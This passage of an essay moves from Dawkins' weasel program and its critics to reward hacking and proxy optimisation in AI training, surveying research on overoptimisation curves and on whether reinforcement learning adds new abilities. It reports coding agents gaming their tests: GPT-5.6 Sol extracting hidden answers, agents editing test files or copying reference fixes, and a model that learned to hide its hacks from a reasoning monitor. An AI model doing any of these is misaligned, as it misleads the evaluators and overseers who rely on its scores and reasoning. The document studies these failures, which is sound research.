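His explanation of Holloway's mistake is less convincing than his program. He argued that selection acts on a whole animal, so if a mouse is born with mutations for both larger ears and darker eyes, selection cannot keep one and discard the other. But Holloway's program also keeps or discards whole strings. The two rules differ in how they combine the parts of a string into a score, and the weasel program itself adds up points for single letters.

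### Which strings are really the target

Felsenstein agreed with Roy's criticism but did not think Roy's rule was the only correct one. He wrote that natural selection could work in either way, and in other ways too. Since he treats the fittest genotypes as the nearest thing to a target, the real target is all 33.5 million strings with the maximum score under Holloway's rule, and the two phrases under Roy's.

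The genetic code resembles Holloway's rule. DNA specifies each amino acid in a protein with a group of three letters, and several amino acids have two spellings that differ only in the last letter. A chain of 25 such amino acids has 2²⁵ spellings, all producing the same chain. The spellings can differ slightly in their effects, but biologists would not call a gene that mixed spellings from two lists a failure of evolution.

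Holloway's own examples fit Roy's rule better. A shoe with a lace on one side and a strip of velcro on the other will not stay fastened, but his scoring method would give it full marks. The same goes for a wing made from unrelated parts of a bird's wing and a bat's.

This leaves Holloway's conclusion without support. If the mixtures are as good as the phrases, the program found a good solution. If they are worse, a score that represents fitness should be lower for them, and Roy's program shows that selection can then find one of the phrases. Either way, the search succeeded by Holloway's scoring rule, but that rule did not match his description of what it was for.

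One commenter in Roy's thread defended even the mixture as a great improvement on random letters that still conveyed some of the meaning. A reader might well guess that it has something to do with a weasel, but this was partly luck, because the program did not score meaning.

Holloway's argument would be stronger if it used a fitness function on which selection actually gets stuck. A mixture might be less fit than either complete solution but fitter than anything one small change away, leaving a lineage that reached it with no improving step. Biologists do find fitness landscapes with several peaks, so this is a reasonable worry, but neither program has such a trap below the maximum score.

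Roy's rule does make it hard to switch solutions after finding one. To change METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL into IT LOOKS LIKE A WEASEL TO ME one letter at a time, a string would have to pass through a score of 16, and the one-child program would reject the first step. Under Holloway's rule, every string along the way can have the maximum score.

Holloway wrote about the subject again in Mind Matters' *Dawkins’ Weasel Program vs the Information Life Acquires En Route* (2022), but he did not answer Roy or Felsenstein. He took the conversation between Hamlet and Polonius, blanked out some words and filled the gaps with random ones. He said selection could restore Shakespeare's words but could never produce a conversation between Elon Musk and the board of Twitter, because the speakers' names were not among the blanks. That is true, but it is a limit on which texts the program can generate. The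 two-phrase program can generate both of its phrases and gives each the maximum score, so such a limit does not explain its results.

*Weasel Ware* has another example of a score that doesn't match the declared target. The page describes searches that rank strings by some other property, such as the number of vowels, and reports that these searches do much worse at finding a target phrase. It concludes that copying, mutation and selection are not enough without a suitable ranking. That is correct, but a search that rewards vowels has a different target from the weasel phrase. Only 10 of the phrase's 28 characters are vowels, so the search will move away from the phrase, towards one of the 5²⁸ strings made up entirely of vowels.

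Holloway could have predicted his result before running the program by working out which strings would get full marks. This is easy when the score is the sum of 28 separate points, but much harder when the candidates are too varied to count and the score depends on many things at once, as it often does when engineers train AI systems.

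## What the objection implies for AI systems trained against a fixed proxy

Holloway's two-phrase program got the maximum score without producing either of the phrases he had in mind. Engineers who train AI systems risk the same result because they can rarely score exactly what they want, so they use a proxy, a measurable substitute for the goal. For example, a company that wants a helpful chatbot may train it using a second program's predictions of which answers people would prefer, and one that wants working software may count how many automated tests the software passes.

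Much of this training is reinforcement learning. A neural network attempts a task, a scorer grades the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make attempts like the highly graded ones more likely. Researchers call the grade a reward, and they call it reward hacking when a system earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend.

The critics of the weasel program were right that a search takes its direction from its scorer. If the scorer contains mistakes, the search follows those too. Both sides in that dispute were arguing about biology, so applying the point to AI is an inference that depends on how closely training a network resembles breeding a string.

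Suppose Dawkins had mistyped three letters of the phrase he stored. A higher score would still mean a better string at the other 25 places, so the program would soon get those right. It would also fill the three mistyped places with wrong letters, stop, and report a perfect score. Only somebody who knew the line from *Hamlet* could spot the error.

With the mistyped phrase, the string improves until 25 characters are right and then stays there, but in many real cases pushing the proxy higher eventually makes the result worse. In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people put pressure on them. Goodhart's law is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." RLHF Book's *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation* applies Goodhart's observation to rewards.

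### Surprises from a test

The objection to the weasel program is that a search can only return what its programmers put in. Someone who accepts this might conclude that an AI system trained on a score we defined can't surprise us, and find that reassuring.

The objection is roughly true when the score contains a stored answer, but false when the score is a test, because anything with the measured property passes. Thomas's program beat the road network he expected because he had asked only for a short network.

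AI systems have produced less welcome surprises. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR then estimates the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time.

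GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited the test instead of doing the task. In one case, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids, and it detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR's estimate depends almost entirely on how it treats those attempts.

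| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from one model on one set of tasks. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, so the 270-hour figure is a poor guide to how much work the model could do without cheating. METR also thinks the wording of its instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the gap doesn't reflect the model's tendencies alone.

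The second of METR's examples has no counterpart in the weasel program. The program's memory holds the target phrase, but the strings cannot access it. A coding agent, an AI system that can run commands and edit files, may be able to find a stored answer and copy it.

*LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training such agents, gives some idea of how often this happens. Before the developers added defences, agents read the project's version history in 4.6 to 20.5 per cent of cases, edited the test files in 2.4 to 19.4 per cent and downloaded the reference fix in 1.9 per cent. The developers then hid the history, blocked network access and withheld the tests until grading. They also found that in 2.5 per cent of cases the grader itself applied the reference fix, so the reward did not depend on what the agent had done. This resembles the version of the weasel program that stores the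 phrase and breeds from a random offspring.

### What designers build into a test

A test can have assumptions built in even if nobody stored an answer in it. Whoever writes the test has to decide what to measure, and those decisions often reflect ideas about how someone should solve the problem, so a high score is not necessarily neutral evidence of success.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions usually mix ends, which people want for their own sake, with means, which people believe will lead to those ends. A system trained on the mixture is rewarded for the means even where they no longer serve the ends.

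An audit by OpenAI shows how this happens in software tests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real projects. Each requires fixing a reported fault, and automated tests check whether the fix works. Developers used it as a standard measure of coding ability until February 2026, when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended dropping it.

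OpenAI's auditors took the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent, or 82 problems:

- In 35.5 per cent, the tests insisted on details of implementation that a correct solution didn't need.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for functions that the problem description never mentioned.
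- The other 5.1 per cent had various other faults.

These rates don't apply to the whole benchmark, because the auditors chose problems that a strong model had trouble with. If all the other problems were sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up about 16 per cent of the 500.

One of the problems is to make a diagram tool read the type labels in Python code. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. The problem description doesn't mention that name, so a correct solution that uses a different one will fail. Nobody could have written this test without knowing the original solution, so by that criterion it contains part of a stored answer. The test also favours any model that had already seen the original fix, which is a separate issue.

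In another problem, the original programmers fixed three bugs at once. The description covers only one, but the tests check all three, so models often fixed the bug they had been told about and still failed.

OpenAI suggested SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The company later audited that benchmark too and found serious flaws in about 30 per cent of its 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

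Tests can also be too lenient. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 recorded attempts from a coding model's training set. In 19.4 per cent of them, the submitted fix passed the tests but behaved differently from the original fix on a case that the problem report described. The model had learned from these attempts as examples of success.

In its audit, OpenAI objects to tests that reject a solution merely for departing from the original fix, while *Auditing Reward Hackability* treats that fix as the standard of correct behaviour. The approaches are compatible, since two fixes can differ in their code and still behave alike. But the second audit relies on a stored answer to find where the tests go wrong, so it would miss any mistake in the tests that the original fix shares.

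### Gao's curves

To measure how far a proxy departs from a goal, researchers need to know the goal, and they usually don't. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this problem by inventing a goal. They studied reward models, which are programs trained on human choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people will prefer. Because human choices are expensive, they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of humans, and called its output the gold score.

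The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. Gao and colleagues used these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, an unchanged language model writes n answers and the answer with the highest proxy score is selected, much as the weasel program picks the best of a single litter. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the network the previous step produced, as in cumulative selection.

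With both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell. The proxy score went on rising, so anyone watching only the proxy would have seen steady progress. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. They fitted the gold score R with two formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model before and after optimisation, which measures how much its probabilities of giving each possible answer have changed. The gold score is set to 0 at the start. The constant α describes how much the model gains from optimisation, and β how strongly the losses set in.

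The gold score peaks at distance d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. If x is d divided by its value at the peak, then α and β cancel out, and the gold score as a fraction of its maximum is x(2 − x) for best-of-n and x(1 − ln x) for reinforcement learning.

| Distance, relative to the peak | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
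| 0.5 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 0% | 61% |
| 2.72 | −195% | 0% |

According to these formulas, best-of-n loses all its gains at twice the peak distance, and reinforcement learning loses them at 2.72 times. The table does not show that reinforcement learning is safer, because reinforcement learning travels much further for the same improvement. The lower rows also depend on how well the formulas hold at long distances. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with 60,000, and its prediction held up well.

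They attribute the shortfall mainly to two causes, the first of which is noise. If the proxy equals the gold score plus an independent random error, selection partly favors answers whose errors happen to raise the proxy. When the gold score and the error are both normally distributed and equally variable, half of any gain in the proxy is a real gain in the gold score. A larger proxy gain therefore still brings a larger real gain, so noise of this kind can't make the gold score fall.

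They attribute the fall to answers unlike any that the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may learn to reward length, and optimisation will then keep lengthening answers after this has stopped helping. The mistyped weasel phrase can't cause such a decline because its score treats each position separately and doesn't become less reliable outside a particular range.

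Larger proxies and more training data both reduced the damage, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model did not exploit the proxy any more than a smaller one, but the experiment compared only two sizes. Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that more capable systems might do so and break the trend. METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that the warning was justified, though METR was studying software tests rather than reward models.

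The experiment is also limited, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, because it measures only how far the proxy departs from the labels. When the labels come from people, they may differ from what those people want, for instance when a labeler prefers an answer that only looks right.

### What has changed since 2022

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted the results of these methods, with half the error of a simple quadratic alternative. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

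The main addition concerns the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no tidy rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the problem as picking the best of many answers whose true quality nobody can see. They prove that the average gain in true quality can be at most

σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is how much the answers vary in quality, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a given prompt. They also show that a well-chosen set of comparisons can come within a constant factor of this limit.

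The formula takes the smaller of the amount of optimisation, K, and the logarithm of the amount of relevant data, log(pM). Once K exceeds log(pM), the proxy provides no more information, and further optimisation at best gains nothing. The weasel program had a similar limit, since information about the phrase could enter only through the choice of parents.

The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. Under a rule of this form, doubling the possible gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

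Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score reached at any amount of optimisation. The square root of log M accounted for 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in these peaks, far more than a straight line did. This is strong evidence that growth is very slow, but weaker evidence for the square root, because a plain logarithm fitted about equally well with the smallest proxy. None of the tests used human judges, and all of them involved selecting from answers that an unchanged model had already written, so they do not show whether the rule holds when training alters the model.

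### Training a model on tests with loopholes

In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) built 256 programming tasks with known loopholes, such as tests that an agent could edit or a comparison that it could rig to report equality. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on these tasks for 160 steps, with 256 attempts per step. The training procedure compared attempts at the same task and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. A separate checker, which the training never used, recorded whether each passing solution really worked.

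Almost nothing changed for about 50 steps. Then hacking spread quickly, and by the last ten steps 66 per cent of attempts passed the tests by exploiting a loophole. On 120 new tasks with their loopholes left open, 83 per cent of the trained model's attempts were hacks. Its real ability had hardly changed. Given eight attempts at each new task, it solved 21.7 per cent of the tasks, compared with 24.2 per cent before training.

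The experiment shows how strongly training can amplify a shortcut once the model has found it, but not how readily a model finds one, because Lu and colleagues had first trained the model on 3,000 examples of hacking and 8,000 honest ones. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, tried many kinds of reinforcement learning on models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. *Investigating reward hacking* reports that these models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless they were instructed to look for hacks.

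The rates in *LEGO-RL* suggest that other agents need less encouragement to hack, at least when the project's files contain an answer. How soon hacking appears probably depends on how capable the model is and how easy the loophole is to reach. In the weasel program, random changes eventually find any given improvement, but a language model will rarely find a trick that it is very unlikely to try.

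*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) objects to the word "hacking". On this view, the designers specified the wrong reward and the model did an excellent job of maximizing it. That describes Holloway's program exactly, because the score was its only information about what he wanted. It describes GPT-5.6 Sol less completely, because some of METR's tasks explicitly forbade the strategies it used. A model that can read instructions may have good information about what people want and still do something else that scores better.

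### Selecting a network instead of a string

The weasel program scores strings and outputs a string. The search ends once METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL appears, and the phrase has no further use. Training scores a network's attempts at particular tasks, but its output is the network itself, which will later be used on tasks that nobody scored. Dawkins's biomorph program is a closer match to training, because the user chose among bodies while the program passed on genes.

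Because of this difference, it matters how a system reaches a high score. The weasel phrase is the same 28 characters whichever mutations led to it. But if a coding agent finds the original fix in a project's history and copies it, the software works, yet training has still strengthened the habit of looking for fixes to copy. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) treats such cases as false positives at the level of behaviour, separate from cases where tests accept faulty software. It reports that agents can pass the tests and still seek shortcuts after developers have closed the known leaks, and it recommends monitoring how agents arrive at their solutions.

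The difference also limits what we can infer about an AI system's aims. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that a network trained to earn reward need not have reward as its aim. He defined a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing its task (eating pizza, in his example) over completing the task without reward. Training strengthens whatever computations led to reward in the past, he argued, and they need not include any concern with reward itself.

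The weasel program supports part of his argument, that a process can select for a property without producing something that pursues it. The program selected for matching a phrase and produced a string that matches it, but the string isn't trying to match anything. However, a string doesn't pursue anything at all, so we can't use the program to predict what a network will pursue.

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly from the rewards it receives, without having it plan ahead using a model of the world. Others think he still gave the wrong impression. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, reports that the pseudonymous writer Gwern considers reward to be the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The questioner asked for proofs or experiments that would show when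 each side is right.

Reward hacking does not settle this disagreement. A model that edits the tests may be seeking reward wherever it can get it, or it may have learned only to edit tests in coding exercises. These possibilities lead to different behaviour only in unfamiliar situations. As a small piece of evidence, Lu and colleagues report that their best method eliminated exploitation of two types of loophole that had never appeared in training, which implies that some of their other models did exploit them. Those models seem to have learned something more general than a list of tricks, though it could still be a habit of taking shortcuts rather than a desire for reward.

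Anyone deciding whether to trust a system trained against a flawed proxy has reason to expect flawed behaviour on tasks like those used in training, but can't predict from that flaw alone what the system will do on other tasks.

### Correcting the proxy during training

The discussion so far has assumed that the proxy stays fixed during the search, but some of these problems become less serious if engineers can update it. Random changes to the weasel program's target make the string worse, as the earlier calculation showed, but corrections make it better. If someone corrected one of the mistyped letters in the target at the end of the run, the one-child program would need another 728 tries on average to catch up.

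Gao and colleagues predicted what updating would do for reward models. Suppose developers divide the same total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new proxy before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by

βd log k

By this formula, the second round adds 0.69βd, the third another 0.41βd and the fourth another 0.29βd. The loss from random noise in the proxy does not change.

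In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran such an experiment with four rounds. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, although here too a larger model stood in for the humans.) In each round they collected preferences about the latest model's answers and trained a new reward model on them. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but for most methods the gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method they tried. Training each new reward model on the data from all the rounds so far worked best.

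These results broadly agree with the prediction, but they don't directly test the formula, because Wolf and colleagues gave every round a full course of training instead of dividing a fixed distance among the rounds.

For software tests, updating means closing loopholes as the model finds them. Lu and colleagues compared this with other responses to a suspected hack.

| Response | Hacks, as a share of all training attempts | New tasks solved within eight attempts |
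|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Penalise hacks found by reading the model's reasoning and code | 39.6% | 24.2% |
| Remove the task from training | 44.6% | 21.7% |
| Penalise hacks found by checking what the code does | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Repair the tests | 0.06% | 46.7% |

Penalising hacks that a monitor noticed in the model's written reasoning backfired. The model kept hacking but stopped revealing it in its reasoning, and after step 67 the monitor caught fewer than 1 per cent of cases. METR was reassured that OpenAI does not train its models against their written reasoning, because that would pressure them to conceal their intentions. Removing tasks also failed, because only 5 of the 256 were left by step 55.

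Checking what the code actually did stopped nearly all the hacking, whether the response was a penalty or a repair, so the reduction was due mostly to the detector. The model learned better from repair than from the penalty, although the difference, 46.7 per cent against 38.3, is only ten tasks out of 120.

In the repair method, the attempt that exposed a loophole keeps its reward, so the model gains nothing by disguising it. A larger language model then proposes a change to the tests or their surroundings. The change takes effect only if the task stays the same, the hack fails, and the tests still accept a reference solution and earlier solutions that raised no suspicion. These checks are necessary, since 61.9 per cent of the repair tests that language models wrote in *Auditing Reward Hackability* rejected the original fix. A stored answer can therefore help check the tests during training,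 provided that the agent can't read it.

An accurate check on the real goal would make this easier. *Steering RL Training* compared several ways of discouraging hacks and found that, with a monitor that classified every attempt correctly, training could stop the hacking and produce a model that matched or beat one trained without loopholes. But developers who had such a monitor for everything they cared about would not need a proxy.

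Without one, they can correct only the errors they detect. Lu and colleagues also tried tasks whose only weakness was too few tests. There the detector had to generate new inputs and look for passing solutions that gave different outputs on them. Hacking fell to about a tenth of its former level, a smaller improvement than on tasks with an obvious breach such as an edited test file.

Corrections to the proxy may also come too late, because a network can retain what it learned from an earlier version. The weasel program, by contrast, keeps no trace of an old target once the string has changed. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting each round from the original model was reliable, though it limited how much the model could improve. When they carried the trained model forward instead, it often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, even with a better reward model.

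## Whether the reward or the starting model supplies the answer

A network that keeps behaviors from an earlier reward also keeps what it learned before it received any reward. The weasel program starts from random letters, so METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL can come only from its scorer. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a pretrained language model, which has already learned to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. The right answer to a problem may therefore already be among the model's likely outputs, and the reward may only have to make it more common.

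### Knowledge the search starts with

Dembski and Marks give a small example of such a head start. A typist who knows nothing about English has to treat all 27 characters as equally likely, so each one carries 4.76 bits. If the typist knows how often each character occurs in English, the average falls to about 4.05 bits. Dembski and Marks call the difference, 0.709 bits per character, active information.

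That comes to about 20 of the phrase's 133 bits over 28 characters, before any scoring. A monkey whose typewriter favoured common letters in the right proportions would need roughly 10³⁴ tries instead of 10⁴⁰, about a million times fewer but still hopelessly many.

Pretraining captures far more about English than its letter frequencies, and a language model's training data probably included *Hamlet*. Suppose a model, prompted for a remark about a cloud, produces the weasel line once in 1,000 attempts. Selecting the line would then take only about 10 bits, because pretraining would have supplied the other 123.

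### How much a reward can convey

In much of the training that teaches models to reason, a program checks the final answer and marks each attempt right or wrong. One such mark conveys at most one bit. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This reaches one bit only when the model succeeds half the time. It falls to 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10 per cent and 0.08 bits at 1 per cent. The model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, as in the Needle problem.

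*LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, applies this to real training runs, counting at most one bit per attempt. The company's own run used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made 5.3 million attempts in training, so its rewards supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes.

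Pretraining can supply much more information. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), a model can gain about 3 bits from each token (a word or part of a word) for most of pretraining, and OpenAI's GPT-4 learned from about 10¹³ tokens. That gives a limit of about 3 × 10¹³ bits, more than five million times the limit for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rewards. Both are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it did learn. The article also notes that bits differ in value, since knowing whether a solution works is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

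Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how little a reward needs to add to the starting model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, by adjusting only 13 numbers. Fixed random matrices spread the effect of those numbers across the network. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 76 to 91 per cent.

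The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Since the random matrices don't depend on the rewards, everything the rewards contributed has to fit into those 208 bits, plus fewer than 3 for picking the best of seven learning rates. The same kind of count gave the limit on how fast the weasel program could find its phrase. The weasel phrase alone needs 133 bits, so 208 could not hold the answers to thousands of maths problems. Nearly everything the model used to solve them must have been in the starting model.

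The gain on GSM8K may be smaller than it looks, because a table in the same paper lists the untrained model at 88.2 per cent and the 13-number version at 91.8. Across six maths tests, however, the average rose from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent, about two thirds of the improvement from training every parameter.

A small change can also be hard to find. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes compressing a 4-billion-parameter model's gains from training into a few kilobytes. The researchers first trained a teacher model without limiting the size of its changes, then trained the compressed version to imitate it. When they instead trained the compressed version directly on rewards, the accuracy they could guarantee fell by about 15 per cent on average.

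### Rewards that convey nothing

If a reward only has to bring out what a model already knows, even a bad reward might work. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model its developers had specialised for mathematics. Before training with such rewards, it scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, a standard maths test.

| Answers that earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
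|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| Answers matching the untrained model's most common one | 27.1 points |
| Answers matching a chosen wrong one | 24.1 points |
| A random half of all answers | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 points |

The random reward carries no information about which answers are correct, yet it produced almost three quarters of the gain. When the weasel program breeds from a random offspring, it makes no progress, because nearly every string it could drift to is gibberish. Qwen had a much better starting point. It often reasoned by writing Python code, even though it could not run the code, and 60.9 per cent of its answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0 per cent of those without. During training, the share of answers with code rose from 65 per cent to over 90 per cent.

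If every answer had used code and such answers had stayed as accurate as before, the overall score would have been 60.9 per cent, a gain of 11.5 points. So nearly half of the 21.4-point gain must have come from something other than the change of style.

In a later version of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to the training procedure, which limits how much a single update can change the model. Although random rewards should not favour one style over another, this limit can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

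The starting score is also disputed. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least beat what a better prompt achieves on its own, and Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, puts the critics' figure for the untrained model at 64.3 per cent. From that baseline, the random reward adds only 6.5 points and the correct one 14.2. This weakens the claim that random rewards improve reasoning, but not the claim that pretraining supplied the ability, since a prompt can't teach a model much mathematics either.

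Some of the ability may come from memorisation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, shown the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, reconstructed the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B did so in 3.8 per cent. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch Qwen from reasoning to retrieving memorised answers. If so, the program would contain a copy of the answer, stored in the network rather than the scorer.

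The results on newer questions fit this suspicion. On AIME 2025, a competition whose questions postdate the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed scores by anywhere from -0.4 to +4.5 points. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) objects that the problems used for training do not appear among Qwen's listed sources. But a model could still have memorised the test questions even if the problems used to train it were new to it.

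Shao and colleagues found that the same rewards did little for Llama and for OLMo2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, and sometimes made them worse. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) later complicated this finding by reporting that a version of OLMo2 improved its score on held-out problems from 20.5 per cent to as much as 68.5 per cent after training with coin-toss rewards. The training prompts contained random tokens instead of questions, together with an instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning. The outcome was very different without the instruction. The experimenters saw the same pattern in Qwen and Llama models.

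Neither the rewards nor the random tokens contained any mathematics, so the model must have had the ability beforehand. Part of the gain may come just from the model learning to put its answer where the checker reads it.

### Giving the untrained model more attempts

If pretraining supplies the solutions, the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) should also find them given enough attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. It counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was right.

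The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised first-attempt accuracy from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

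Training can raise a model's average accuracy on the first attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10 per cent of attempts, and training raises the rate to 90 per cent on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. Average first-attempt accuracy rises from 10 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, and the trained model will solve only one.

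Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base models' late successes to check whether they were lucky guesses. For 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that one base model solved, at least one attempt reached the answer by valid steps. The results were similar in programming, where guessing is much less likely to work.

They acknowledge that even random typing would produce every solution with enough attempts. Their result is interesting because the base models needed so few. A solution that turns up once in 1,024 attempts is 10 bits away from the base model, whereas the weasel phrase is 133 bits away from a random typist.

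They also tested distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger model, and found that it raised the success rate at every number of attempts. The contrast makes sense because a written solution gives the learner something to copy at every token, while a reward indicates only whether the whole attempt worked.

### Whether training can produce something new

Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would let a model surpass its base version. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that early training mainly taught a model to format its answers correctly. After the model seemed to have stopped improving, another 2,000 steps raised its accuracy under lenient marking from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent.

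*Ring-Zero* (2026), a paper on a trillion-parameter model, reports the opposite order. The share of problems the model solved within 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while its first-attempt accuracy kept climbing. Its developers say training expanded what the model could do, but they also describe the new reasoning patterns as "dormant during pretraining", which is close to what Yue and colleagues argued.

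Much of the disagreement is about what counts as already present in the starting model. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that training raised the share of problems a model solved within 256 attempts from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent. They take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge. By the standard Yue and colleagues used, however, a rise is evidence that the reward supplies the answer. The high starting figure does support Bangera and Gupta, as does another of their tests, in which reasoning errors were no easier to detect from the model's internal activity after training than before.

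A single overall percentage can also hide changes in both directions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, while others stopped being solvable. Luck could account for part of this. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row 77 per cent of the time, so 256 failures don't prove that the base model couldn't solve a problem. Luck is a harder explanation to sustain for a second experiment, in which a model updated only on the hardest group of problems solved more problems on difficult tests within 256 attempts than the base model did.

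*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that partly supports both sides. A long solution succeeds only if every step does, so the steps' chances of success multiply. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole solution right about once in a million attempts and will almost never receive a reward for a finished solution. But if the same steps occur in easier problems, and training on those raises the success rate of each step to 90 per cent, the model will solve the hard problem about one time in eight.

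The easier problems serve the same purpose as partial credit in the weasel program. The starting model could already produce each step, but it could not produce the whole solution in an affordable number of attempts.

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can combine steps learned in pretraining into new strategies comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They built an artificial system of rewriting rules, so they knew exactly what their model had seen in pretraining. Reinforcement learning first made single steps more reliable, then joined several steps into valid shortcuts that the model reused. The shortcuts emerged only if pretraining had organised the basic steps in a way that reinforcement learning could build on.

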